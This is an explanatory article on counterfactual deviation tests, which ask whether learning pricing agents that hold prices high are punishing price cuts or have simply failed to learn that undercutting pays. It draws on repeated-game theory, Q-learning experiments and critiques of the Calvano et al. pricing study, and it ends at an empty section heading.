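# Counterfactual deviation tests for reward-and-punishment strategies in learning agents

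## What a reward-and-punishment strategy is, and why outcomes do not reveal one

Suppose two online shops sell similar goods and have both held a high price for months. If one cut its price, the other might cut its own and keep it low long enough to make the first shop's cut unprofitable. In that case, the prospect of retaliation may be what keeps both prices high. If the other shop would instead leave its price unchanged, the first shop could profit by cutting, and the high price needs some other explanation. We can't tell these cases apart from the price history until one shop cuts its price.

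A counterfactual deviation test examines how software sellers that learned their pricing by trial and error behave when one of them is forced to deviate. The experimenter overrides one agent's choice for a set number of periods (a forced deviation), hands control back, and compares what follows with a baseline run that has the same agents, starting state and random draws but no forced choices. The agent whose choice is overridden is the deviator, the agent whose reaction is being studied is the responder, and the period-by-period difference between the two runs is the impulse response. Most of the evidence comes from simulated pricing markets, but the same question arises wherever learning agents maintain cooperation that each could profit from breaking.

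### The repeated game

Economists model the two shops as players in a repeated game. Each period, the same players face the same choice, see what everyone did, and collect a payoff. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count. A seller that earns π₀ now, π₁ next period and π₂ after that values the stream at π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + ⋯. At δ = 0.95, a common choice in the pricing experiments, a profit twenty periods away is worth about 36 percent as much as the same profit today.

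Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the one-shot Nash price, no seller would gain by changing only its own price if the market opened just once. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Prices or profits above the one-shot Nash level are called supracompetitive.

The standard test market comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. It has two sellers with a unit cost of 1, and each picks from fifteen prices. A version small enough to work through by hand appears in a critique of that paper by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), *Artificial Collusion*, who keep only the one-shot Nash price, 1.4729, and the monopoly price, 1.9250. A seller's profit in one period is then:

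| | Other seller prices high | Other seller prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices high** | R = 0.3375 | S = 0.1180 |
| **Seller prices low** | T = 0.3679 | P = 0.2229 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns more at the low price whether the other prices high (0.3679 against 0.3375) or low (0.2229 against 0.1180), yet both earn 51 percent more when both price high than when both price low. The letters R, S, T and P traditionally stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. The name "punishment" can mislead, because P is what each seller earns when both price low, whether or not either is punishing the other.

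If the market opened only once, both sellers would price low. When it opens repeatedly, a price cut today can affect what the other seller charges tomorrow.

### Rules that punish

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that chooses the present action based on past play. It specifies an action for every possible history, including those that never occur. If a seller remembers only the last period and there are two prices, it can remember four outcomes: both sellers priced high, only it priced high, only the other priced high, or both priced low. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Den Boer and colleagues write each rule as four letters, which give the seller's next price after each outcome in that order, with C ("comply") for the high price and D ("defect") for the low one.

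Always-defect, DDDD, charges the low price whatever has happened. Grim trigger, CDDD, charges the high price as long as both sellers did so last period, and after any lapse it charges the low price permanently. Tit-for-tat, CDCD, copies the other seller's last move. It became famous through Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Axelrod recalls on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that it was the simplest entry submitted and that it won both the first tournament and a larger one with 62 entries.

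Win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC) repeats its last action if the payoff was high (R or T) and switches if it was low (S or P). In the evolutionary simulations of Nowak and Sigmund (1993), *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, the rule had two advantages over tit-for-tat: it recovers from occasional mistakes and exploits players who cooperate unconditionally.

Grim trigger is the two-price form of an older and more general idea. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied players who keep to a profitable joint outcome until somebody departs from it, and then revert to the one-shot Nash outcome for the rest of the game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that these strategies form a perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In a perfect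 equilibrium, no player gains by departing from its strategy after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. The punishment meets this condition because no player can do better alone once everyone is playing the one-shot Nash outcome, so players have no reason not to carry out the threat.

Tit-for-tat fails the same requirement in the two-price market. Suppose the other seller follows tit-for-tat and has just cut its price once. A patient seller earns more by letting the cut pass, which returns both to the high price at once, than by retaliating, which starts an endless alternation of cuts. It would therefore rather not carry out its threat. Den Boer and colleagues searched all 256 pairings of the sixteen rules for pairs in which each rule is a best response to the other in every situation. They found at most three: both sellers on always-defect, both on grim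 trigger, or both on win-stay-lose-shift. The last two pairs qualify only for certain combinations of patience and random experimentation.

Reversion to Nash can never punish a firm more harshly than ordinary competition would. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, looked for the harshest punishments that identical firms can credibly threaten and found that they consist of a stick followed by a carrot. The stick hurts more than a return to Nash would. The carrot, according to passages reproduced in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), is the most collusive output level that the punishment itself can sustain.

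The MIT OpenCourseWare chapter *Application: Implicit Cartels* describes the mechanism for firms that choose how much to produce. Play starts in a Carrot state, in which every firm restricts output. If every firm does what the current state requires, the next period is Carrot. If any firm does not, the next period is Stick, in which all firms produce so much that they may well lose money. A firm joins in the punishment, even though it hurts that firm too, because refusing brings another Stick period and delays the return to Carrot. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) generalizes this by showing that any path of play supported by some perfect equilibrium is also supported by a simple one, with a single fixed punishment for each player. The punishment need not depend on how the player deviated, and it can restart from the beginning if the player tries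 to escape it.

Win-stay-lose-shift has much the same structure, with a mild punishment. After a seller cuts its price, both sellers price low for one period and then return to the high price. If a seller prices high during the low period, another low period follows.

### Collusion as a kind of strategy

In everyday speech and much of computer science, sellers collude if their prices are too high. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) applies the term "algorithmic collusion" to learning algorithms whose prices end up above the one-shot Nash level. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion more narrowly, as the use of strategies that reward a firm for abiding by a supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. The literature on deviation tests mostly follows this definition. Under this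 definition, conduct is collusive because a firm's price today affects its rivals' prices tomorrow, and the high price is a result of that causal link.

His example of high prices without collusion is a price floor above the competitive level, which firms could lobby the government to impose. Every price would then be supracompetitive without any firm threatening another. Because no court will enforce a collusive bargain, he also requires the punishment to be severe enough that abiding is more profitable than undercutting, and credible, in that the firms have an interest in carrying it out.

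By this standard, a seller that charges the monopoly price whatever its rival does (CCCC) is not colluding, although two such sellers earn as much as any cartel could. Grim trigger is harder to classify. It rewards and punishes, but one accidental price cut ends the high prices permanently, and den Boer and colleagues leave it to the reader's definition whether it counts as collusion. For learning agents generally, a reward-and-punishment strategy is a rule that keeps to a joint outcome while others do and responds to deviations so that deviating brings no gain. Collusion is genuine when such strategies keep prices high, and spurious when prices stay high because the agents never learned that cutting them is profitable.

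Customers pay the same whether collusion is genuine or spurious, but genuine collusion may last longer. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop software that grossly fails to optimise, so high prices caused by error should be temporary, whereas high prices could last if no program would earn more by changing its own price. This assumes a firm can tell that its software could earn more, which is not obvious when profits are above the competitive level and the firm is satisfied with them. Still, a better learning algorithm should remove spurious collusion, and it might make genuine collusion easier to sustain.

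Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, complain that machine-learning papers often use "collusion" for any price above the benchmark. They hold that the evidence must come from the agents' policies, which must at a minimum depend on past play.

### The same play from different rules

Suppose the two sellers in the small market have settled at the high price. Eight of the sixteen rules prescribe the high price after a period in which both sellers charged it. If both sellers use rules from these eight, they stay at the high price once they reach it, so 64 of the 256 possible pairs of rules produce the same data. Settled play visits only one of the four situations, which is called on path, and uses only one letter of each rule. The other three situations are off path, meaning that the sellers would reach them only after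 a departure. The letters for those three situations determine whether a rule punishes a departure.

A longer record does not help, because the sellers keep repeating the one situation that cannot reveal whether they are using such a strategy. Theory also does little to narrow the possibilities. Fudenberg and Maskin state the classical folk theorem, under which any feasible outcome can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to and the players discount the future little enough. High prices are therefore consistent with equilibrium punishment, but so are many other outcomes, and the theorem does not establish whether a learning process would find any of them.

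An intervention does help. Force one seller to price low for a single period and then let it follow its own rule again. Without the cut it would have earned 0.3375 in every period. If both sellers follow the same rule, this is what comes next:

| Rule of both sellers | Prices after the forced cut (deviator, responder) | Deviator's profit, from the cut onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always high (CCCC) | high, high at once | 0.3679, then 0.3375 for good |
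| Grim trigger (CDDD) | low, low for good | 0.3679, then 0.2229 for good |
| Tit-for-tat (CDCD) | high, low; then low, high; and so on | 0.3679, 0.1180, 0.3679, 0.1180, … |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC) | low, low once; then high, high | 0.3679, 0.2229, then 0.3375 for good |

Four pairs that looked identical now produce four different price paths. Against the unconditional seller, the cut earns the deviator an extra 0.0304 with no later loss. In the other rows, the responder's reaction lowers the deviator's later profit. Whether this loss is at least as large as the gain, and so deters the cut, depends on the discount factor.

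A forced price cut lasting one period cannot distinguish every pair of strategies. For example, one rule (CDCC) matches tit-for-tat except that it returns to the high price after both sellers have priced low. After a one-period cut, two sellers using CDCC fall into the same alternation as two using tit-for-tat, because the two sellers never price low in the same period. If the test holds the deviator's price down for two periods, both sellers price low in the second. Two tit-for-tat sellers then stay at the low price, while two CDCC sellers return immediately to the high price. Which strategies a test can distinguish therefore depends on the off-path situations that the forced deviation reaches.

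Researchers who study people have the same difficulty. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that experimenters observe choices, never strategies, and that the field has either inferred strategies from choices or asked subjects to state them directly. Inference can be biased towards punishment. In the experiment *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people tried to identify the strategy behind records of play, and when several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to pick one that punishes. The same bias may affect people who infer punishment from a price chart.

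Harrington points out in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents* that nobody can look up a human manager's pricing strategy, whereas an algorithm contains its strategy in written form. In the two-price market, reading the strategy is enough, because it is only four letters long. With fifteen prices, even a one-period memory gives 225 situations, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits. One can still look up any single entry, but to learn how the entries work together, one has to start from a departure and follow the two rules forward, which is what a deviation test does.

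### How the agents learn

The agents in these pricing experiments mostly use Q-learning, which Calvano and colleagues chose partly because a few parameters describe it completely. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a. This number is its current estimate of the discounted profit from taking a in s and choosing well from then on. In the pricing market, s is the pair of prices from the last period. After each period the agent updates only the cell it has just used, by the formula Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]. Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how much new experience displaces old. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, but with probability ε it picks at random to explore other actions, and ε shrinks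 towards zero during the run. The experimenters treat a run as converged once the best action in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Under certain conditions, Q-learning converges to the best possible policy in a fixed environment. Two agents that learn against each other have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. The experimenter can check only after the run whether they have settled and whether either could do better against the other.

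## How learning agents reach high prices without punishing anyone

Two sellers can settle at a high price because neither has learned that undercutting the other would be profitable. A seller that learns by trial and error has only the results of its own trials to go on, and its rival was also trying out prices during them. Researchers have described several ways such learning can lead to high prices. A deviation test has to rule these out before anyone can attribute the prices to punishment, so it matters what each one implies would happen after a forced price cut.

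Spurious collusion is easiest to recognise in agents with no memory of past prices. If the experimenter freezes the policy by switching off learning and exploration, a memoryless agent cannot react to a price cut, so the responder's price stays the same and the deviator keeps its extra profit. Results can be much harder to interpret when agents keep learning during the test, or have a memory but never learned to use it.

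### Learning only from the price charged

The Q-learning agents described above update their estimate only for the price they have just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) call this asynchronous learning in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* and compare it with synchronous learning, in which a seller also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

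In the basic market, two sellers offer identical goods at a unit cost of 2, buyers pay up to 10, and the cheaper seller gets all the sales. The agents have no memory and give no weight to future profits, so reward-and-punishment strategies are impossible. The highest one-shot Nash price is 2.13. In 100 runs, synchronous learners always ended at that price, after about 105 periods. Asynchronous learners never ended below 5.06, and their median price was 8.34.

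One of the asynchronous runs settled at 8.89, where the sellers split the market and earn about 3.45 each. Either could take the whole market and earn about 6.8 by charging one grid step less. A seller won't do this if it estimates that the lower price would earn less than 3.45. The estimate can be that low because the seller last tried the lower price when its rival was charging even less, so it sold nothing. Each period without sales at that price cuts the estimate by a tenth, so one that started at 15 falls below 3.45 after fourteen such periods. The seller then doesn't return to the lower price and correct the estimate, because its current price keeps earning more than it expects from any other. Asker and colleagues prove that asynchronous learners can settle at any price on the grid, depending on their starting estimates. Synchronous learners that give no weight to future profits can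 settle only at a Nash price.

When policies of this kind are frozen, a forced price cut brings no response. If learning stays on, the cut can raise the deviator's estimate of what the lower price earns. Suppose that estimate starts at 3.0. Two forced periods at a profit of 6.8 raise it to about 3.7, which is more than the high price earns, so the deviator keeps undercutting after the experimenter stops forcing its price. Its rival, now selling nothing, starts to try other prices. The resulting price war could look like retaliation on a chart, although neither seller has a rule for responding to the other.

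More sellers make this outcome less likely. With three asynchronous learners, 71.5 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, and with ten only 0.1 percent did.

### Starting values and exploration

Asker and colleagues drew their starting estimates from between 10 and 20, although no seller could ever earn more than 8. Programmers use such optimistic initialization to make an agent explore. Each price the agent tries earns less than estimated, so it lowers its estimate for that price and tries another. It stops exploring when a price earns more than its estimates for the rest. By then it has tried each price against a rival that was also changing its prices, so its estimates may be badly wrong for a rival that has settled.

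Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, suspected that this way of exploring caused the high prices, and tested the idea by changing it. Their market also had two sellers of identical goods, with a unit cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and fifteen possible prices. One set of agents started with optimistic estimates and always chose the price that looked best. The other started with neutral estimates, equal to the average profit against a rival that prices at random, and explored by picking random prices, less and less often as the run went on. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

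Without memory, the optimistic agents ended up pricing far above cost. The randomly exploring agents almost always reached 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never ended more than one step above it. Calvano and colleagues then gave the agents a one-period memory but made them so impatient that no future punishment could matter. The optimistic agents still priced high, while the random explorers still priced competitively. The random explorers raised their prices only when they became patient, eventually earning more than 80 percent of monopoly profit.

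Calvano and colleagues also forced agents to defect. The patient agents that explored randomly punished the defections, but the optimistic agents, which either lacked memory or had a discount factor close to zero, did not. This is good evidence that the test can distinguish genuine from spurious collusion, although the spurious cases included only agents that could not punish or had no reason to. Patient agents with both memory and optimistic starting values are a harder case, because they could have learned to punish and could also have failed to learn that cutting prices is profitable.

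Random exploration lowered prices less in the market of Asker and colleagues, who added it to the optimistic starting values instead of replacing them. At their heaviest setting, agents were still picking prices at random in about 40 percent of periods when the exploration phase ended, and the median price was 4.15, nearly twice the Nash level. Both groups find that more random exploration lowers prices, but they disagree on whether prices fall all the way to the Nash level. The starting values probably explain much of that difference.

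### Estimates that rise and fall together

The sellers in those runs settled on a fixed price. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe memoryless agents that never settle but still cooperate most of the time. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players each hold 2 dollars and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. At g = 1.8, both earn 3.6 if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8, so each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

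Suppose two Q-learners are both contributing. Occasionally one experiments by keeping its money and earns 3.8, which gradually raises its estimate for keeping the money. Once that estimate exceeds its estimate for contributing, the agent switches. Its partner now earns only 1.8 by contributing and soon switches too. Each then earns 2, and because both now keep their money in nearly every period, their estimates for doing so fall quickly. They rarely try contributing, so their estimates for it hardly change and still reflect the time when both contributed. Contributing soon has the higher estimate again, both return to it, and the cycle restarts.

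Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each agent's payoffs depend on what the other does. In a continuous-time approximation of the learning process, agents that start with identical estimates always end up keeping their money if the rate of exploration is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At g = 1.8 this threshold is two-thirds, so the agents would have to act at random in two out of every three periods to guarantee that outcome. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on their starting estimates. The cycles disappear if the agents update both estimates at the same speed.

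Coupled agents could appear to punish deviations in a test that leaves learning on. If the experimenter forces one agent to defect for long enough, the other's estimate of the value of cooperating falls until it defects too. After the forcing ends, both defect for a while and then return to cooperation, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But the same cycles occur in the baseline run, where neither agent is forced to defect, and the responder would not react at all if policies were frozen.

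### Experiments that coincide

Trying the same prices at the same time can also mislead sellers. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied bandit algorithms, which track only how each price has performed and ignore the rival's price. They used a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which scores each price by its average past profit plus a bonus that is larger the less often the seller has used that price. The seller then charges the price with the highest score. The rule involves almost no randomness, so two sellers that see the same results make the same choices.

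In the main market studied by Hansen and colleagues, production is free and a seller's demand is 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. The Nash price is 0.4 and the joint monopoly price is 0.8. A seller whose rival charges 0.8 could raise its profit by a third by cutting its own price to about 0.53. But if both sellers' prices always move together, p equals q and demand appears to be 0.48 − 0.3p. A price increase seems to lose only a third of the customers it would lose if one seller raised its price alone, so 0.8 looks like the most profitable price. Hansen and colleagues note in their online appendix that a firm that does not observe its rival's price cannot distinguish the effect of that price from random error.

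The sellers' experiments coincide more closely when their profit figures are less noisy. When random error dominated the figures, the two sellers' choices diverged, and long-run prices were statistically indistinguishable from 0.4. When the figures were precise, prices were statistically indistinguishable from the monopoly level, and the sellers were within one cent of each other in 69 percent of simulations, compared with 3 percent in the noisy case. Replacing the UCB rule with one that chose a random price 1 percent of the time restored Nash prices at every noise level. However, *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports that a little randomness or asymmetry in how UCB learners break ties may fail to stop them from colluding, even when neither has any information about the other.

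A UCB seller should barely react to a single forced price cut, because one unusual profit hardly changes an average over many thousands of periods. A long series of forced cuts should lower prices permanently, because it separates the two sellers' experiments and lets the deviator estimate the profit from cutting its price alone.

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that simultaneous experiments can also mislead Q-learners. Each agent forms its early estimates while the other is also exploring. As both explore less, the profits they would actually earn change, but the old estimates persist, so the agents may never discover that a price cut has become profitable. Lambin applies this explanation to the 2020 pricing experiment of Calvano and colleagues, in which agents with a memory did respond to forced cuts. He argues that the way the agents learned produced both the high prices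 and the apparent punishments, and that the punishments do not cause the high prices. If he is right, a price drop after a forced cut does not by itself establish genuine collusion.

### Agents with a memory they do not use

An agent that can see past prices may still charge the same high price regardless of them. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) call this naive collusion in *Learning to Charge More*. It extends the two-price market's CCCC rule to any number of prices. They show that Q-learners follow it if, when exploration ends, each agent's table gives the high price the highest value in every situation and no estimate for deviating from the shared high price exceeds the value of charging it forever. Two agents following this rule are not in equilibrium unless the high price is itself a one-shot Nash price, because otherwise either could gain by cutting its price.

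Chica and colleagues also show that sellers can lock in a high price starting from a table of zeros. Suppose every seller draws the same high price in every period of the exploration phase. The estimate for repeating that price rises above zero, while the estimates for all other prices stay at zero because nobody has tried them. When exploration ends, each seller picks the price with the highest estimate and never learns that undercutting would have been more profitable. The proof gives an explicit lower bound on the probability of this, but with two sellers and fifteen prices the bound is at most about 1 in 50,000. It therefore shows that lock-in can happen but gives little information about how often. The same argument applies to a competitive price, so chance during exploration can lead to either outcome.

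A forced price cut leads to different results in these two cases. With naive collusion, as with CCCC, the responder keeps its price. Chica and colleagues point out that a test for punishment can therefore miss these high prices. In the zero-table case, the cut puts both sellers in a state where all their estimates are tied, so they pick prices at random. If the locked-in price was near the top of the range, prices fall on average, and an experimenter who averages over many runs could mistake this random pricing for retaliation.

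Something similar may have happened when Asker and colleagues tested asynchronous learners that had a memory and valued the future. In two example runs, they turned learning off and forced one seller a single step below the price of 10. The other seller's price jumped around for 20 to 30 periods, then settled into a constant price in one run and a regular oscillation in the other. An erratic path like this is unsurprising, because the agents' estimates for situations that settled play never visits depend largely on random starting values. A clean return to the high price would not prove punishment either, since play can drift back there for other reasons.

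### High prices without threats or mistakes

In every case so far, at least one seller could earn more but has not noticed. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which neither seller's algorithm contains an explicit threat and neither seller would gain by switching algorithms. One seller uses a no-regret learner, whose long-run average profit is at least what the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever happens in the market.

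An example shows how this can keep prices high. Suppose production is free, a buyer takes the cheaper offer, and the monopoly price is 1. The unresponsive seller draws its price at random, so that the chance of its price exceeding any p between 0.37 and 1 is 0.37/p. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at any price in that range, and adjusting the distribution slightly makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The unresponsive seller makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, which also earns it 0.37 on average. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, whereas competition would drive the price almost to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find the same figure numerically as a lower bound.

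The unresponsive seller has a reason not to undercut all the time, because the learner would gradually adapt and lower its own prices. This adaptation has some of the effect of a threat, but it works slowly and only while learning is on. Forcing the unresponsive seller to cut its price for one period would produce almost no reaction, while forcing it to keep its price low for a long time would bring the learner's prices down too. If the learner is frozen, it can't adapt, so undercutting would look enormously profitable. The test would then attribute the high prices to a mistake, even though neither seller can gain by choosing a different algorithm.

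Researchers dispute whether to call this collusion. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) objects that collusion requires non-competitive choices by at least two parties, and here one seller behaves competitively. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that an audit could catch the other seller by using a stricter standard, calibrated regret, which tests whether a seller would have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. Two sellers cannot both meet that standard while prices stay above the competitive level. Both objections concern which seller to blame. High prices can still persist without an explicit threat or an obvious error, so it is unsafe to infer from a lack of punishment that the agents failed to learn.

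### Removing memory or foresight

Most of these mechanisms don't require agents to have a memory or to value future profits, so the experimenter can run a simple check before any deviation test. The experimenter retrains the same kind of agent without a memory, or with a discount factor of zero, and sees whether prices stay high. An agent without a memory cannot react to a price cut, and an agent with a discount factor of zero is not deterred by later retaliation. If prices stay high, something other than punishment can produce them in that market.

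Asker and colleagues ran this comparison with asynchronous learners. The median price was 8.34 with neither memory nor foresight, 8.75 with memory alone and 10 with both. The highest Nash price on the grid for the agents with memory was 2.51, so about five-sixths of the rise above that price occurred without foresight. Synchronous learners, by contrast, priced competitively without foresight, but their median price rose to 6.25 with memory and a discount factor of 0.95. Some of that increase may come from incentives like those of a trigger strategy, because a synchronous learner can calculate what a price cut would earn today but has only untested estimates of what would follow.

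The evidence on the 2020 experiment's market conflicts. Lambin replicated the experiment and found that agents without a memory also reached supracompetitive prices, which he takes as refuting the punishment account. Calvano and colleagues found that memoryless agents priced close to cost when they explored at random, but they used identical goods, while the 2020 market had differentiated ones. With identical goods, a small undercut nearly doubles a seller's profit, so the opportunity is much harder to overlook. This may explain part of the disagreement.

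Prices may also stay high because the agents haven't trained for long enough. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in a class of pricing games, memoryless Q-learners eventually reach the Nash price if they keep exploring. But in their simulations, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor. The update rule suggests why. When an agent tries a price that earns nothing, it still credits that price with the discounted value of its best alternative. At a discount factor of 0.95, a useless price can therefore be valued at 95 percent of the best one, and each new trial restores estimates that earlier losses had lowered. Xu and Zhao found that prices reached the Nash level in a manageable time once they stopped at least one agent from exploring unprofitable prices.

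This makes the foresight check hard to interpret. Xu and Zhao's agents cannot threaten anyone, yet their prices come down sooner when the discount factor is lower. A fall in prices after the experimenter lowers the discount factor therefore doesn't show that threats had been keeping prices high. A cleaner comparison is to retrain the agents without a memory, keeping the discount factor, exploration schedule and training time unchanged. If the retrained agents still reach high prices, they show that punishment was unnecessary in that market. But they are different agents from any particular pair trained with a memory, which may have learned to punish anyway. Finding out requires forcing a deviation on that pair.

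## The original pricing experiment

Calvano and colleagues gave the forced-deviation test its present form in 2018, when they circulated the first version of the paper they published in 2020. They wanted to know whether the collusion in their runs was genuine or spurious.

### The market and the training

The two sellers offer slightly different products, and buyers can also choose to buy nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

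q₁ = exp[(2 − p₁)/μ] ÷ (exp[(2 − p₁)/μ] + exp[(2 − p₂)/μ] + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. Economists call this logit demand. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing, and μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products are. At a smaller μ, buyers switch more readily to the cheaper seller. The fifteen available prices are about 0.04 apart and run from 1.43, just below the one-shot Nash price of 1.47, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price of 1.93.

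A one-period memory gives each agent 225 situations, so its table has 3,375 cells. Each cell starts at the discounted profit its price would earn against a rival pricing at random. The learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. In period t, an agent picks a random price with probability exp(−0.000004t), which is 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 0.25 percent after 1.5 million. Random exploration alone updates each cell about twenty times, so the starting values hardly matter by the end.

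Calvano and colleagues ran this market 1,000 times. On average, a run took more than 1.5 million periods to meet the 100,000-period convergence rule. They measured the profit gain, which is 0 percent if the sellers earn the one-shot Nash profit and 100 percent if they earn the monopoly profit. The profit gain averaged 85 percent, and it stayed between 70 and 90 percent when they varied the learning rate and how fast exploration declined.

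In 28 percent of the runs, both sellers settled on the same constant price. In another 37 percent, they settled on constant but different prices. In the rest, prices repeated in a cycle, usually two periods long.

### The forced price cut

Once a run had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to charge its static best response for a single period, meaning the price that earns the most in that period if the rival's price stays the same. The other agent followed its learned rule throughout, and the deviating agent returned to its own rule in the next period. Demand was constant and exploration had ended, so the baseline was the settled price or cycle repeating forever. For cycles, the researchers repeated the test from every point and averaged the results.

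The sellers most often settled on a price of 1.78, at which each earns 0.322 per period. Under the demand formula, the static best response on the grid is 1.62, which raises the deviator's profit to 0.354 for one period. In the next period, the responder cuts its price to about 1.54 and the deviator prices at about 1.56, so the deviator earns only about 0.25. That loss is already more than twice the gain from deviating, and prices take several more periods to recover.

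Calvano and colleagues also forced every other possible price cut. Their online appendix gives these averages for sellers that had settled at 1.78:

| Forced price | Responder's next price | Deviator's next price | Periods until prices return | Change in deviator's discounted profit | Share of cuts that did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | about 1.54 | about 1.56 | 5.9 | −4% | 99% |
| 1.51 | about 1.54 | about 1.55 | 5.7 | −3% | 98% |
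| 1.62 | about 1.54 | about 1.56 | 5.9 | −3% | 97% |
| 1.74 | about 1.54 | about 1.55 | 5.6 | −3% | 98% |

The responder cuts its price by about 13 percent whether the deviator undercuts it by 0.04 or by 0.35. Other settled prices give similar results. Prices usually return after five to seven periods, and the deviator usually loses 3 to 4 percent of its total discounted future profit. At a discount factor of 0.95, that total is twenty times the profit of one period, so a 3 percent loss equals about 60 percent of one period's profit.

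Calvano and colleagues conclude that punishment made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Their appendix gives a figure of 93.6 percent for the static best response across the whole experiment. When they held the deviator at the one-shot Nash price for five periods instead of one, the responses had a similar shape.

The pattern is easy to reproduce. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs in the same market. The responder cut its price in 1,013 of them, from 1.78 by an average of 0.30. Prices returned to their earlier level in 98 percent of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average, and the forced cut was not profitable in 92 percent. They nevertheless deny that this pattern establishes deterrence.

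Researchers still use the static best response as the standard forced deviation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports punishments that vary less from run to run than those reported in 2020. But it excludes runs in which the punishment was too weak to deter the forced cut, so the remaining runs cannot show how often deterrence fails.

### Agents without memory or foresight

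Calvano and colleagues also retrained their agents without memory, and the profit gain fell from 85 to 18.5 percent. Part of the remaining gain came from the price grid, which does not contain the exact one-shot Nash price. Two sellers charging the nearest price above it would show a profit gain of about 12 percent.

In this control, Calvano and colleagues not only removed the agents' memory but also set the discount factor to zero, raised the learning rate to 0.25 and made exploration decline 25 times faster, so the runs settled after about 5,000 periods. They reasoned that the discount factor makes no difference to an agent without a memory, since its price today cannot affect its rival's price tomorrow. The discount factor does not change such an agent's best policy, but it does affect how the agent learns. Xu and Zhao found that memoryless agents can take far longer to reach the Nash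 price when the discount factor is high. The control therefore shows that memoryless agents can learn to price competitively in this market, but not that they would have done so under the original training. It does not settle the disagreement with Lambin, whose memoryless agents kept their prices high. The difference between identical and differentiated goods cannot entirely explain that disagreement either, because this control used differentiated goods.

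In a separate control, the agents kept their memory but were made less patient by lowering their discount factor. The profit gain fell smoothly with the discount factor, reaching 16 percent at 0.35. At lower discount factors it rose slightly, although in theory less patient sellers should find it harder to collude. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the learning rule, in which a lower discount factor gives new experience more weight relative to old estimates. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that the fall in profits above 0.35 may partly reflect a change in how the agents learned.

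### The case for punishment

The response counts as a punishment mainly because it makes the forced cut unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues add that the deviator also lowers its own price. After a forced cut to 1.74, for example, it drops to about 1.55 as soon as it regains control, even though the responder was still charging 1.78 in the period before. They infer that the deviator has learned to expect retaliation. They also found that after small forced cuts both prices fall below the forced price, which they would not expect if prices were merely drifting back to their resting level.

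A further argument is that training settings with harsher punishments also produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the responder's price falls to roughly 1.5 or 1.6 almost wherever it started, so a higher settled price means a larger percentage cut. Settings that lead to high prices would therefore show harsh punishments even if the punishments did nothing to keep prices high.

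The responder reacts in the same way to small and large cuts. This is compatible with their interpretation, because in Abreu's theory a single fixed punishment can deter every kind of deviation. But an agent that had learned to price low in almost every unfamiliar situation would react the same way, and the agents' rules look somewhat like this. Among runs that settled at the same pair of prices, the average rule prescribes a high price after that pair and much lower prices elsewhere, with no other recognisable pattern.

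The learned punishments are closest to Abreu's stick and carrot, but prices stay above the Nash level during the punishment and, on average, climb back gradually. No agent learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the amount of exploration during training, since a random price cut would sooner or later have trapped both agents at low prices.

### Markets where the punishment weakens

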